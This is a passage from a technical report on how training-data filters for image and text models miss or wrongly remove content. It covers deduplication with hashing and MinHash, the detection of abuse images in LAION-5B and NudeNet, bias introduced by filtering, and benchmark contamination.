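People who build training sets run into the same errors. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion image-caption pairs, mostly from large web collections such as LAION, and cut them to 103.8 million to make MONET, a public data set for training image generators. Using pHash, they removed about 21.6 million images as duplicates.

The fingerprints worked well for many pictures. Groups of images whose fingerprints differed by two or even four bits were copies with slightly different compression, size or colours. But Aubin and colleagues also found groups of unrelated pictures only one bit apart, closer than some real copies were to each other. One group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. Another contained a shoe, a memory card and a picture of a pill, each in the middle of a white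 background.

pHash also missed copies that someone had flipped or cropped. Aubin and colleagues therefore added a second pass with SSCD, a neural network trained to recognise copies. It describes each image by 512 numbers, which form a learned embedding. The software looked up the 64 nearest neighbours of each image and treated two images as copies if their similarity was above 0.75 on a scale where 1 means identical. This removed another 5.2 million images, including crops, mirror images and copies with watermarks.

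SSCD's developers measured a precision of 90% at this threshold on a standard test. If that held for MONET, about half a million of the removals would be wrong. The real number may be lower, because Aubin and colleagues inspected samples and found that pairs above the threshold were consistently near-duplicates. However, they don't give a measured error rate.

There were two kinds of false match. Two bar charts with the same design but entirely different data had a similarity of 0.92, and two pictures with the same portrait but different quotations had a similarity of 0.91. pHash correctly separated the charts, with a distance of 20 bits, but put the quotation pictures only 4 bits apart. Removing such pictures is a loss, because an image generator could learn from them how to draw text.

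How the software groups images can cause further losses. If image A is similar to B and B is similar to C, the software puts all three in one group and keeps only one image from each group in the data set. If it keeps A, it removes C, even though A and C may look quite different.

### Medical scans and scanned forms

Kirchhoff, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset Collections*, used a stricter fingerprint to find repeated scans in 1,034 public medical data sets containing about 565,000 three-dimensional images. Their software shrinks each scan to a cube of 16 by 16 by 16 points and records whether each point is brighter than the median, which gives a fingerprint of 4,096 bits. It flags two scans as duplicates if their fingerprints differ in at most 100 bits, or 2.4%.

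The team checked 5,000 pairs by hand, each a scan and the closest candidate the software had found for it. Of the 1,000 pairs the software had flagged as duplicates, 989 were, a precision (or positive predictive value) of 0.99. Of the 4,000 unflagged pairs, 3,026 were different scans, a negative predictive value of 0.76. The other 974 were duplicates it had missed, many of them different reconstructions of the same scan or images taken at different stages as a contrast agent spread through the body.

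The 0.76 does not measure recall, because the team chose how many pairs to examine on each side of the threshold. The standard fingerprint found 56,051 duplicate pairs, and the team found another 62,436 by adapting the method to particular data sets and tracing their origins by hand. The fingerprint alone therefore found 47% of the known pairs, and its true recall is probably lower because some duplicates must still be unknown. High precision is possible on such similar-looking images, but here it came with many misses.

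Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, examined 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies. Researchers use these pages to train and test software that sorts documents by type. Larson and Leach found that 35.2% of the test pages had a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages, so a model can score well partly by memorizing training pages.

Larson and Leach argue that perceptual hashes are unsuitable for finding these pages because two scans of one sheet can differ in noise and distortion, and two copies of a form can contain different entries. They did not measure how often hashes fail on such pages, and their argument is doubtful for forms. pHash ignores most fine detail, so two forms with the same printed layout might well get similar codes, as MONET's two quotations did.

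Larson and Leach's own method first uses an embedding to find the ten most similar training pages for each test page. It then counts a pair as duplicates only if the two pages share enough visual details and enough text. On 1,472 pairs they judged by hand, its precision was 100% and its recall 82.9%. Both figures may be somewhat optimistic, because they used the same pairs to choose the thresholds. The recall figure also doesn't account for duplicates that the first step missed.

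Some researchers count two copies of a form as near-duplicates even if people filled them in differently, because the layout reveals the type of document. Aubin and colleagues count two bar charts with the same layout and different data as a false match, because an image generator can learn something from each. Software that matches two images with the same layout but different content could therefore be correct for one training set and wrong for the other.

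## What slips through, and what is lost, when image training sets are screened?

Filters for image training sets have missed photographs of child sexual abuse and removed more pictures of women than of men. Outsiders know more about the first error because the training set involved was public. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 confirmed abuse images behind links in LAION-5B, a collection of 5.85 billion captioned images. Its makers had already run a filter meant to catch such images. Developers had used parts of the collection to train Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator.

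### How LAION filtered its images

LAION, a German non-profit organisation, started with about 50 billion images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each image came with its alt text, the short description that a web designer attaches to a picture. The largest cut had nothing to do with safety. As Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022), in *LAION-5B*, explain, they used CLIP, an OpenAI model that turns pictures and texts into lists of numbers, so that a picture and a fitting caption get similar lists. If a is the list for a picture and b the list for its caption, their similarity is

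cos(a, b) = Σ aᵢbᵢ / (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²).

The team dropped English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all others below 0.26, which removed about 90% of the images.

For its filter against abuse images, LAION cites a procedure that *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021) describes for an earlier collection. The software compared each picture with a list of category words, such as "selfie", "landscape" and "porn". It tagged the picture "NSFW" (not safe for work) if the two closest words were both sexual, and "UNSURE" if only one was. It then dropped tagged pictures whose captions contained words related to children or teenagers. A further check dropped pictures that CLIP placed close to such words, whatever the caption. Other explicit pictures stayed in the collection with their tag.

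The caption check looked only at tagged pictures, so it depended on the tag. LAION tested the tag by hand on 3,456 samples:

| | Explicit | Not explicit |
|---|---|---|
| Tagged | 4 | 73 |
| Not tagged | 8 | 3,371 |

Precision was 5% and recall 33%, even though Schuhmann had set the tag to accept extra false matches to reduce misses. With only 12 explicit pictures in the sample, the true recall could be between about 10% and 65%. The 8 misses in 3,456 pictures would correspond to about 950,000 untagged explicit pictures in the full collection of 413 million, though Schuhmann concluded that explicit pictures were rare enough for the tag's errors not to matter.

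Schuhmann and colleagues screened LAION-5B with a new classifier that scored each image from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to be unsafe. It flagged 3% of the images, which the team left in the dataset so that users could remove them if they wished. They warned that harmful images were "likely to pass" their filters and that the filters would probably remove some harmless ones too.

### How Thiel found the abuse images

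LAION-5B contains links and captions, so users have to download the pictures from the original websites. Most American institutions are not legally allowed to view or possess child sexual abuse material (CSAM), even for research. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, therefore searched the dataset without looking at the pictures. His team sent links to Microsoft's PhotoDNA service, which fetched each picture and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.

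The service accepted five links a second by default, Thiel told Hendrix (2023) in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would have taken 37 years. Thiel started with the pictures that LAION's own classifier had scored as most likely to be unsafe. His team examined more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of the collection, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

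The team sent PhotoDNA's hits to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, whose staff may legally view such images, to be checked. Thiel used the confirmed images as starting points for a nearest-neighbour search, which finds the pictures whose CLIP numbers are most similar to those of a given picture. Without the check, a false match on a harmless photograph would have led the search to similar harmless photographs.

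In one part of the collection, 27 matches led to 2,773 candidates, according to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and PhotoDNA matched 88 of them, or about one in 22. The 88 included only 43 distinct images, some of which appeared up to eight times.

To find unlisted images, Thiel also ran a classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, and sent its highest-scoring pictures to the Canadian Centre. Finally, he compared exact hashes of known abuse images with hashes that other researchers had already computed for the collection. This comparison was fast and needed no downloads, but it could find only identical files.

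404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) reports that the team found 3,226 suspected abuse images and that outside experts in Canada confirmed 1,008 of them. This 31% confirmation rate is not the search's precision, because some of the other 2,218 images may have gone offline before anyone could check them, and in other cases the experts could not judge the person's age from the picture.

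### Why the count is a lower bound

A list-based search misses unlisted images, some altered copies and any picture that has gone offline. If F is the number of images found, k the share of illegal images that are on the list, r the share of listed images that the software recognises, and a the share that are still online, the total is roughly

N = F / (k × r × a).

About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, so a search that found 1,000 images would imply a total of about 1,430, even with a complete list and perfect software. If the list contained half of the illegal images and the software recognised 80% of those, the total would be about 3,570. The half and the 80% are guesses, and the share of dead links may be higher for abuse images, since Thiel expects them to disappear from the web faster than other pictures. He guessed that the collection contained two to five times as many abuse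 images as he had found.

Experts could normally estimate how many abuse images slip through by checking a random sample of links, but such images are too rare for that here. LAION later removed one link in about 2.6 million. At that rate, a random sample of a million links would probably contain no abuse images.

### What LAION removed in 2024

LAION took the collection offline on 19 December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, the following August. LAION (2024) explains that it compared exact hashes of the images with lists from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. These lists contained about 16 million hashes, and Thiel supplied 3,114 more from his own search. Using exact hashes let LAION remove links without opening them.

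| Source of the list | Matching entries in LAION-5B |
|---|---|
| Thiel | 1,714 |
| Canadian Centre for Child Protection | 1,129 |
| Internet Watch Foundation | 18 |
| All lists, counting each entry once | 2,236 |

LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound" on the number of links to abuse images known to its partners, because many of the links must already have been dead. It also says the figure refutes claims of many thousands of such links. But the bound holds only for exact copies of listed images, because exact hashes don't match resized or recompressed copies.

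The overlaps between the lists also suggest that the search missed some images. At least 1,089 of the 2,236 entries, or 49%, matched only Thiel's list, although the two organisations' lists were thousands of times longer. Thiel's list covered only about 54% of the entries that matched theirs. If it covered the same share of all the abuse images in the collection, dividing its 1,714 entries by 0.54 gives a total of about 3,150. The true number could be higher, because the Canadian Centre had checked Thiel's results and the lists probably overlap more than independent ones would. It could also be lower if some of Thiel's unconfirmed suspects were harmless.

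At least 1,400 of Thiel's hashes matched nothing, even though he had presumably taken them from pictures in the collection. LAION does not explain this. One possibility is that some websites changed their image files between the making of the two sets of hashes.

LAION also argues that about 1,228 of the 2,236 links were probably dead, because Thiel had confirmed only 1,008 as live. But 522 of the entries did not match Thiel's list, so his failure to confirm them is weak evidence that they were dead.

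LAION concluded that filters like its original ones could not guarantee protection, and it advised other developers to use lists from child protection organisations. With such lists, LAION would have caught far more of the known abuse images while assembling the collection, because it had the pictures themselves at that stage and could have computed perceptual fingerprints before any of the links died. Thiel told Hendrix that the lists would have let LAION remove 100% of those images, but that is too optimistic, since even PhotoDNA misses some altered copies.

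To catch images that were not on the lists, LAION removed many other pictures. One version of Re-LAION-5B leaves out pictures with an unsafe score above 0.95 if their captions also contain suspicious words. This removed 65 million image-text pairs, about 29,000 for every link that matched a list. A stricter version leaves out nearly everything scoring above 0.45, which removed 176 million pairs, about 79,000 per match.

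LAION chose a cutoff of 0.95 because most of the matches had scored above 0.99 and, according to LAION, none had scored below 0.95. But its own chronology mentions 92 samples from Thiel with lower scores. LAION's staff did not inspect individual pictures, so nobody knows how many of the 65 million were illegal, how many were legal pornography and how many were neither.

### Dead links and old copies

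A dead link prevents new downloads of a picture but doesn't remove the copies developers already have. A developer who downloaded the collection in 2022 may still have an abuse image that vanished from the web in 2023, while one who started in 2024 never received it. Two models described as trained on LAION-5B may therefore have learned from different pictures, and a later auditor can't reconstruct either set from the links that still work.

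Dead links also make complaints hard to check. 404 Media reports that in August 2022, someone flagged an entry in LAION-5B whose caption seemed to describe child abuse. One of the collection's engineers replied seven months later. By then the link was dead, and he removed the entry because of its caption.

Removing a link from the official version does not remove it from the copies. LAION had already produced subsets, including one of 120 million attractive pictures and one of 170 million high-resolution ones, and other people had made more. The Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* notes that it is hard to clean a collection or stop its distribution when no central authority hosts the pictures.

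Publishing a corrected data set can also help people find abuse images. If LAION had deleted only the suspected links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of them. Thiel gave this as a reason for withdrawing such data sets or changing them drastically. LAION hid the suspected links among tens of millions of other entries it removed. People with old copies can delete every entry that is missing from Re-LAION-5B. This works only if they know they have a copy and take the trouble to clean it.

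Models trained on the old pictures also remained in circulation. When LAION released the cleaned collection, Thiel praised the improvements but said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models", according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. An early version of Stable Diffusion was easy to download until that week, when the company Runway took it down.

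### NudeNet

NudeNet, a smaller collection, had a much higher concentration of abuse images. It contains more than 700,000 pictures from social media, image hosts and pornography sites, and researchers use it to train classifiers that recognise nudity. In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reported that nearly 680 of the images showed known or suspected child sexual abuse, or other harmful and abusive material involving minors. More than 120 showed victims the Centre had identified or already knew of.

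This is about one image in 1,000, compared with one in 2.6 million for the links that LAION removed. Part of the difference must come from the sources, since a collection of nude pictures is far more likely to include abuse images than a sample of the whole web. The Centre also searched differently, using image-matching software and human reviewers, while LAION relied on exact hashes. The Centre did not search NudeNet for abuse images it didn't already know about, so the 680 is also a lower bound.

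Academic Torrents had offered NudeNet for download since June 2019 and removed the images after the Centre complained. By then the Centre had found more than 250 academic works that cited the collection, used it or used a classifier trained on it. Of the 50 it examined, 13 had used the images and 29 had used the classifier. Some filters against explicit images were therefore trained on a collection that nobody had properly checked for illegal ones.

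Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem to varying degrees. He could examine LAION-5B only because LAION had published it. Outsiders can't run the same search on a company's private training set, so the public cases don't show whether private sets contain more or fewer abuse images.

### The harmless pictures that filters remove

Schuhmann admitted in 2021 that LAION's filter against abuse images dropped many pictures that were not problematic. He considered this acceptable because a vast number of other pictures could still be collected. This argument works if the lost pictures resemble those that remain. If a filter wrongly removes 5% of harmless pictures at random, the developer can download more and end up with much the same mixture. But if it mostly removes one kind of picture, the same filter will leave the same gap in any new downloads.

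OpenAI ran into this problem with DALL·E 2, an image generator it released in 2022. In *DALL·E 2 Pre-Training Mitigations* (2022), OpenAI explained that it had set its classifiers' thresholds to remove all of the bad pictures, even if that meant losing good ones. It reasoned that developers can teach a model something new later much more easily than they can make it forget something.

The filtered model was more biased than an unfiltered one. OpenAI gave the prompt "a ceo" as an example: the unfiltered model already tended to produce more men than women, and filtering amplified this bias. The filter had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the training data by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI aims to make DALL-E safer but runs into unexpected side effects*. If the two words had been equally common before, "woman" would have fallen from 50% to 47.8% of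 their combined uses.

OpenAI suggested two causes. The original data may have shown women in sexual contexts more often than men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been more likely to flag a harmless picture if it showed a woman. The 14% and 6% can't distinguish between these explanations. For example, out of 1,000 pictures of women and 1,000 of men, both of these filters would produce the observed figures:

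| | Explicit pictures removed | Harmless pictures removed |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A, women | 135 | 5 |
| Filter A, men | 55 | 5 |
| Filter B, women | 80 | 60 |
| Filter B, men | 30 | 30 |

Filter A makes few mistakes, while nearly half of what filter B removes is harmless. Somebody would have to look at a sample of the removed pictures to tell the filters apart, and only OpenAI has those pictures.

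OpenAI corrected the imbalance by reweighting, or making some of the remaining pictures count more in training. For instance, to restore the old frequency of "woman", each remaining picture with that word would need a weight of 1/0.86, or about 1.16. Each picture with "man" would need 1/0.94, or about 1.06. After OpenAI's reweighting, the frequencies were within about 1% of their old values.

Reweighting can restore how often women appear, but it can't bring back the pictures that were removed. If a filter removed every photograph of breastfeeding, giving more weight to photographs of women in offices would return the count of women to its old level, but the training set would still have no photographs of breastfeeding. The word frequencies also don't measure how often groups appear when captions rarely mention them.

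OpenAI later loosened its filters. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that less selective filters gave DALL·E 3 more training data and reduced its bias against generating women. OpenAI relied more on later safeguards, such as having ChatGPT refuse certain requests. Developers can take this approach with sexual imagery that is legal to keep in training data, but not with abuse images, which are illegal to possess regardless of any later safeguards.

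### Screening in 2026

MONET, the public set of 103.8 million images from 2026, still follows the older approach of accepting false matches to avoid misses. Aubin and colleagues first dropped 1.29 million LAION images missing from the stricter version of Re-LAION-5B. At most a few thousand of these could have been among the 2,236 matches and their duplicates, so LAION had removed more than 99% of them for other reasons, mainly their unsafe scores.

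They then ran three classifiers for explicit content and removed every image that at least one of them flagged, another 1.19 million in total. Suppose each classifier misses 20% of explicit images and wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, only 0.8% of explicit images get past all three, but together they wrongly flag about 0.6% of harmless images, or roughly 700,000 in a set of 120 million. Real classifiers often make the same mistakes, especially if they were trained on similar images, so the combination would probably miss more than 0.8%.

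To check for misses, Aubin and colleagues took a few explicit images, inspected the 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered set, and found nothing harmful. This is good evidence about images similar to the ones they started from, but it doesn't give a recall figure, because an unusual explicit image might not be near any of those. They also don't say how many of the 1.19 million images were harmless.

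The safety filters removed only about 2% of the images that reached them. Much larger cuts came earlier, when Aubin and colleagues dropped low-resolution pictures and those that a model rated as unattractive. These two steps left 91 million of the roughly 2.8 billion images from LAION and COYO, another web collection. If that model rates pictures of some people higher than pictures of others, it could change who appears in the training set far more than a bias in the safety filters would. The same is true of LAION-5B, where using CLIP to compare pictures with their captions removed 90% of the images. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that selecting pictures with CLIP also brings in CLIP's biases.

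## What do text-matching methods miss and wrongly remove?

Text-matching software finds copied wording well but is poor at finding the same content in other words. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) ran published filters on pairs of problems with equivalent content, one from a public test and one from a model's training data. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of the pairs. Text matching also removes passages that many documents lawfully share, such as licences, quotations and standard forms. Hardly anyone has measured how much of this text it removes.

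Developers mostly use text matching for deduplication and decontamination. Deduplication removes all but one copy of each repeated document. Decontamination removes every copy of the questions in public tests, because a model trained on those questions will get an inflated score. The same software could remove copyrighted books or instructions for making weapons, if a developer had a list of them.

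### Exact hashes and shared word sequences

The simplest method deletes any document whose cryptographic hash has already appeared. It removes many documents because the web is full of identical pages. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes a pipeline in which exact hashing removed 66% of the documents and left 12.7 billion. Later stages removed near-duplicates and repeated passages, leaving 9.7 billion documents.

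But a new date in a page's footer is enough to make exact hashing miss a duplicate. *Byte-Exact Deduplication in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports a test on 13,197 prompts that people had typed into a chatbot. Exact hashing marked 5.81% of them as duplicates, while MinHash, a method explained below, marked 31.32%.

To find partial copies, developers look for shared n-grams. An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). "The cat sat on the mat" contains two 5-grams, "the cat sat on the" and "cat sat on the mat". The software indexes the n-grams in the reference texts, then looks up each n-gram of a new document in that index. A smaller n catches more altered copies but also matches more stock phrases.

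Developers define a match differently. OpenAI looked for shared 13-grams when it checked GPT-3 and for shared strings of 50 characters when it checked GPT-4. *K2-Horizon* (2026), on a family of open models, describes a search for 8-grams instead of the tool's default 5-grams, so that a match needs a longer overlap. Some developers also require more than one shared n-gram. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a rule that removes a training document if it contains at least 30% of the 13-grams in any test item. A 40-token question has 28 of these, so at least nine must match, as they would if the document repeated 21 consecutive tokens of the question.

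*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) describes a related method that sorts every position in the corpus alphabetically by the text that follows it. This puts repeated passages next to each other, whatever their length. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) used this method to remove every repeat of more than 50 tokens.

### Bloom filters

An index of every n-gram in a large corpus takes a lot of memory. A Bloom filter needs much less, because it stores only a row of m bits, all 0 at first. For each n-gram in the text, the software computes k hash values, each of which points to one of the bits, and sets those bits to 1. To check a new n-gram, it looks up that n-gram's k bits. If any of them is 0, the n-gram is new. If all are 1, the software treats it as a repeat, although other n-grams may have set those bits. After N different n-grams, the chance of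 such a false match is about

p = (1 − e^(−kN/m))^k.

A Bloom filter never misses an n-gram that it has stored, so the only errors it adds to n-gram matching are false matches. With 4.8 bits per n-gram and three hash values, the probability p that it falsely matches an n-gram it has not stored is about 10%. If the corpus contains twice as many different n-grams as the developer planned for, p rises to 36%.

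The harm from this depends on the rule for deleting text. Suppose the software deletes a paragraph if 80% of its n-grams look like repeats. At p = 10%, it keeps an entirely new paragraph, which looks 10% repeated, but deletes one that is really 78% repeated, because that one looks just over 80% repeated. At p = 36%, it also deletes a paragraph with only 69% real repeats. *FLUX* (2026) reports tests of six target rates from 10⁻¹³ to 10⁻¹ on web text. With too few bits per n-gram, the real rate exceeded the target and the filter began removing unique text.

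### MinHash, step by step

MinHash estimates how much two whole documents overlap. Leskovec (2025), in *CS246*, a Stanford lecture course, starts by turning each document into the set of its n-grams, which he calls shingles. The similarity of two sets A and B is the number of shingles they share divided by the number of different shingles in both together:

s = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|.

This is the Jaccard similarity. If two documents share 3 shingles and contain 8 different ones between them, s is 3/8.

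The software then puts all possible shingles in a random order and records, for each document, only the shingle that comes first. A and B have the same first shingle exactly when the first of all the shingles in either document appears in both. Each of these shingles is equally likely to come first, so the two documents match with probability s. Repeating this with 100 random orders gives each document a signature of 100 numbers, and the share of numbers that match between two signatures estimates s.

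A million documents make about 500 billion pairs, too many to compare quickly even with short signatures. The software therefore cuts each signature into b bands of r numbers and considers only pairs that agree completely in at least one band. The chance that a pair becomes such a candidate follows in four steps:

- All r numbers in a given band agree with probability s^r.
- At least one number in that band differs with probability 1 − s^r.
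- All b bands contain a difference with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
- At least one band agrees completely with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

With 20 bands of 5, a pair with a similarity of 0.4 agrees in a given band with probability 0.4⁵, or about 1%. It agrees in none of the 20 bands with probability 0.98976²⁰ = 0.814, so it becomes a candidate about 19% of the time. At a similarity of 0.8, a pair agrees in a given band with probability 0.328 and in none of the 20 with probability 0.00035, so the software misses about one such pair in 3,000.

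| Similarity | 20 bands of 5 | 10 bands of 10 | 14 bands of 8 | 450 bands of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 19% | 0.1% | 0.9% | under 0.001% |
| 0.5 | 47% | 1% | 5% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 80% | 6% | 21% | 1.6% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 68% | 92% | 99.5% |
| 0.9 | over 99.99% | 98.6% | 99.96% | over 99.99% |

Suppose a developer wants to remove documents with a similarity of at least 0.8. Ten bands of 10 use the same 100 numbers as 20 bands of 5 and produce far fewer false candidates, but they miss 32% of pairs at 0.8. More numbers make the curve steeper and reduce both errors, at the cost of more computing. The last column needs 9,000 numbers per document, as many as the RefinedWeb team used. (Their paper describes 20 buckets of 450. Read literally, this would catch even pairs with a similarity of 0.99 only about one time in five, so they probably meant 450 buckets of 20.)

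A second check can remove false candidates. The Olmo team calculated the exact similarity of the documents that MinHash had grouped. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025) describes a check that needs less computation, which estimates similarity from signatures of 112 numbers (14 bands of 8) and requires more than 0.8. The estimate is rough, and about one in nine pairs with a true similarity of 0.75 would pass. Neither check can recover a pair that never became a candidate, just as the Philips music system never applies its threshold to a song that its search missed.

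### Misses that the curve leaves out

Developers often save memory by splitting a corpus into shards and running MinHash on each one separately, which misses duplicates that are in different shards. The Olmo team used 32 shards. If documents are assigned at random, two near-duplicates have a 1 in 32 chance of landing in the same shard, and about 31 of 100 near-identical copies of a page would remain. *DataComp-LM* (2024) reports that for a reproduction of RefinedWeb deduplicated with MinHash in 16 shards, a single pass over all two billion documents would have removed another 45%.

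Jaccard similarity also works poorly when one document is much longer than the other. A 500-word poem has a similarity of only about 0.01 to a 50,000-word anthology that contains it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports an example from a collection of Polish texts from before 1918. MinHash with 8 bands of 8, which catches 77% of pairs at a similarity of 0.8, removed 418 of 298,102 documents. The developers then checked 2,944 of the remaining documents, and about 6% were at least half contained in the training text.

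### One passage in five versions

In this example, the reference is a 200-word passage from a novel, and every method counts whole words. The table shows how the methods treat an exact copy, a copy with every tenth word changed, a paraphrase, a translation, and a 1,000-word review that quotes the whole passage.

| Document | Same hash | Shares a 13-word sequence | Shares an 8-word sequence | 5-word sequences found in a Bloom filter | Chance of becoming a MinHash candidate (20 bands of 5) |
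|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | Yes | Yes | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Every tenth word changed | No | No | Yes | 51% | 9% |
| Paraphrase | No | Rarely | Sometimes | Few | Low |
| Translation | No | No | No | None | None |
| Review | No | Yes | Yes | 20% | 0.6% |

Changing every tenth word of a 200-word passage leaves unchanged runs of only nine words, so a rule that requires 13 matching words in a row misses the copy. Of the passage's 196 five-word sequences, 100 survive, so the Jaccard similarity of the two versions is 100 / (196 + 196 − 100), or 0.34. Even if the two versions became a candidate pair, a check that requires a similarity of at least 0.8 would reject the pair.

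The review contains every 13-word sequence in the passage, so it would fail the Beam rule as well as the simpler ones, and the developer would lose all 1,000 words. The numbers in the table don't depend on whether the reviewer's quotation is fair use.

No n-gram length can flag the altered copy without also flagging the review, because the longest shared run is nine words in the altered copy and 200 in the review. MinHash gives the altered copy a higher similarity score (0.34) than the review (0.20), but only because this review is long. The same quotation in a 500-word essay would score 0.40.

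Text-matching methods usually miss paraphrases and translations, much as ordinary music fingerprinting misses cover versions. Short quotations are easier to match than short music clips in videos, because a quotation usually keeps the original words, while noise and compression distort a clip. Thirteen words are often enough to identify a book, but these methods match them as easily in a lawful quotation as in a pirated copy.

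### Passages that models complete after their removal

Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues tested whether removing a passage from the training data stops a model from reproducing it (*Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, 2025). They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text, gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document, and found 151,598 cases in which it produced the next 25 tokens exactly. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of the sequences.

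The model had apparently learned many of the sequences from near-copies. Liu and colleagues searched the training data for a few randomly chosen sequences and found near-duplicates of every one. A stricter filter, which deleted any 50-token stretch that shared five consecutive tokens with a target, reduced the share of sequences the model could still reproduce to about 1%. Many of those were easy to predict, such as counting in Roman numerals. But five-token sequences include everyday phrases like "at the end of the", so used generally, this rule would delete a lot of unrelated text.

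The 40% probably overstates how often a model would reproduce a passage from a single novel. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025), which repeats the experiment on another model, reports that many of the memorised sequences were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts appear on the web in many slightly different versions.

People can also evade n-gram filters on purpose. Liu and colleagues took short recent texts that the models could not have seen and created as many as 2,000 altered versions of each, for example by replacing about half the tokens with random ones. After training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could complete one of the texts word for word.

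In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much near-copies contribute compared with exact copies. They inserted artificial 100-token passages into books, each once in its original form and nine times in altered forms. They then trained models on the books, tested how well an attacker could tell which passages the models had seen, and calculated how many exact copies would have had the same effect. A copy with 10 tokens replaced counted as 0.60 to 0.65 of an exact copy, and one with 50 tokens replaced counted as 0.13 to 0.19. By this measure, ten copies of the novel passage with every tenth word changed would have about the same effect as six exact copies, although a 13-word filter would find none of them.

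Paraphrases counted for only 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that kept more of the original wording. So if a developer mainly wants to stop a model from reproducing a book, missing a paraphrase matters less than missing a copy with a few changes. The models had only about 1 to 3 billion parameters, so larger ones might retain more from paraphrases.

Shilov and colleagues also searched SlimPajama, a public dataset whose makers had already removed duplicate documents. They picked 100 sequences that each still occurred about 1,000 times and estimated that each also had about 4,000 altered copies within 14 edits. If each altered copy counts as at least 0.6 of an exact copy, the altered copies together count for more than twice as much as the exact ones. Removing every repeated 50-token passage would still leave about 2,500 altered copies of each sequence within 20 edits. These sequences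 are far from typical, but SlimPajama contains more than 700,000 that occur at least 1,000 times.

### Reworded test questions

A model can benefit from training on a test question even if the wording has changed. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), Yang, Chiang and colleagues had a language model reword the questions of well-known tests, then trained other models on the reworded questions. One model's score on a test of school mathematics rose from 28.7% to 95.3%. In a separate comparison using questions about algebra, sociology and American history, a 10-gram check caught none of the reworded or translated versions.

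That zero is partly a result of the procedure, which checked each rewording with a method such as n-gram overlap and reworded the text again if the check flagged it. The experiment shows that rewording can defeat the filter, but it doesn't measure how often ordinary rewordings on the web get past it.

Spiesberger and colleagues looked for naturally occurring cases in the training data of Olmo 3. They used embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning, to find the closest training examples for each test question, and a language model to judge whether these were equivalent. All the problems in MBPP, a test of basic programming, had at least one equivalent in the training data, as did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. They then ran the standard filters on the equivalent pairs:

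| Filter | CodeForces pairs removed | MBPP pairs removed |
|---|---|---|
| Shared 50-character string (GPT-4) | 6.5% | 0.3% |
| Shared 13-gram (GPT-3) | 6.1% | 0.1% |
| Olmo 3's full procedure | 5.8% | 0.1% |
| MinHash at 0.8 plus 13-gram containment | 0.1% | 0% |
| All tested methods together | 10.9% | 0.6% |

These figures probably understate how well the filters work on all the data a developer collects. The Olmo team had already filtered the data, which removed some of the easy cases. The definition of a duplicate is also broad. One MBPP problem asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its "duplicate" is somebody else's function that does the same thing. Many programmers must have written such a function without ever seeing the test.

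The broad definition is useful for measuring a model's ability, though. Spiesberger and colleagues trained three models on data with four equivalents of each selected question per 10,000 examples. Accuracy on other questions from the same test, which had no equivalents in the data, was 10 to 11 percentage points higher than after training on clean data.

Text-matching methods can also miss exact copies. The Olmo team's data for one stage of training contained word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the questions in ZebraLogic, a test of logic puzzles. The team has since corrected this.

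Developers know about these limits. *K2-Horizon* says its filter will not find paraphrased or translated questions. *MultiSynt/MT* (2026), which covers training text machine-translated into 36 languages, warns that translated questions can pass text-overlap checks and still inflate scores.

### Licences, forms and other lawful repeats

Looser matching would catch more altered copies, but it would also delete different documents that follow the same template. Shilov and colleagues found such documents among the near-copies in SlimPajama, in a series of Wikipedia articles about French communes that differ only in the name and a few facts. Two such 100-word articles that differ in five scattered words have a similarity of about 0.59 with five-word shingles. The novel passage with every tenth word changed had a similarity of 0.34 to the original, so a threshold low enough to catch it would also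 delete one of the two commune articles.

Tests contain standard wording too. Yang and colleagues show two different questions about group theory that an n-gram check confuses because both offer the answers "True, True", "False, False" and so on. Their results also allow an estimate of how often this happens. They tested the 10-gram check on 100 matching pairs and 100 random pairs of questions per subject, and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

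F1 = 2 × correct hits / (2 × correct hits + false matches + misses).

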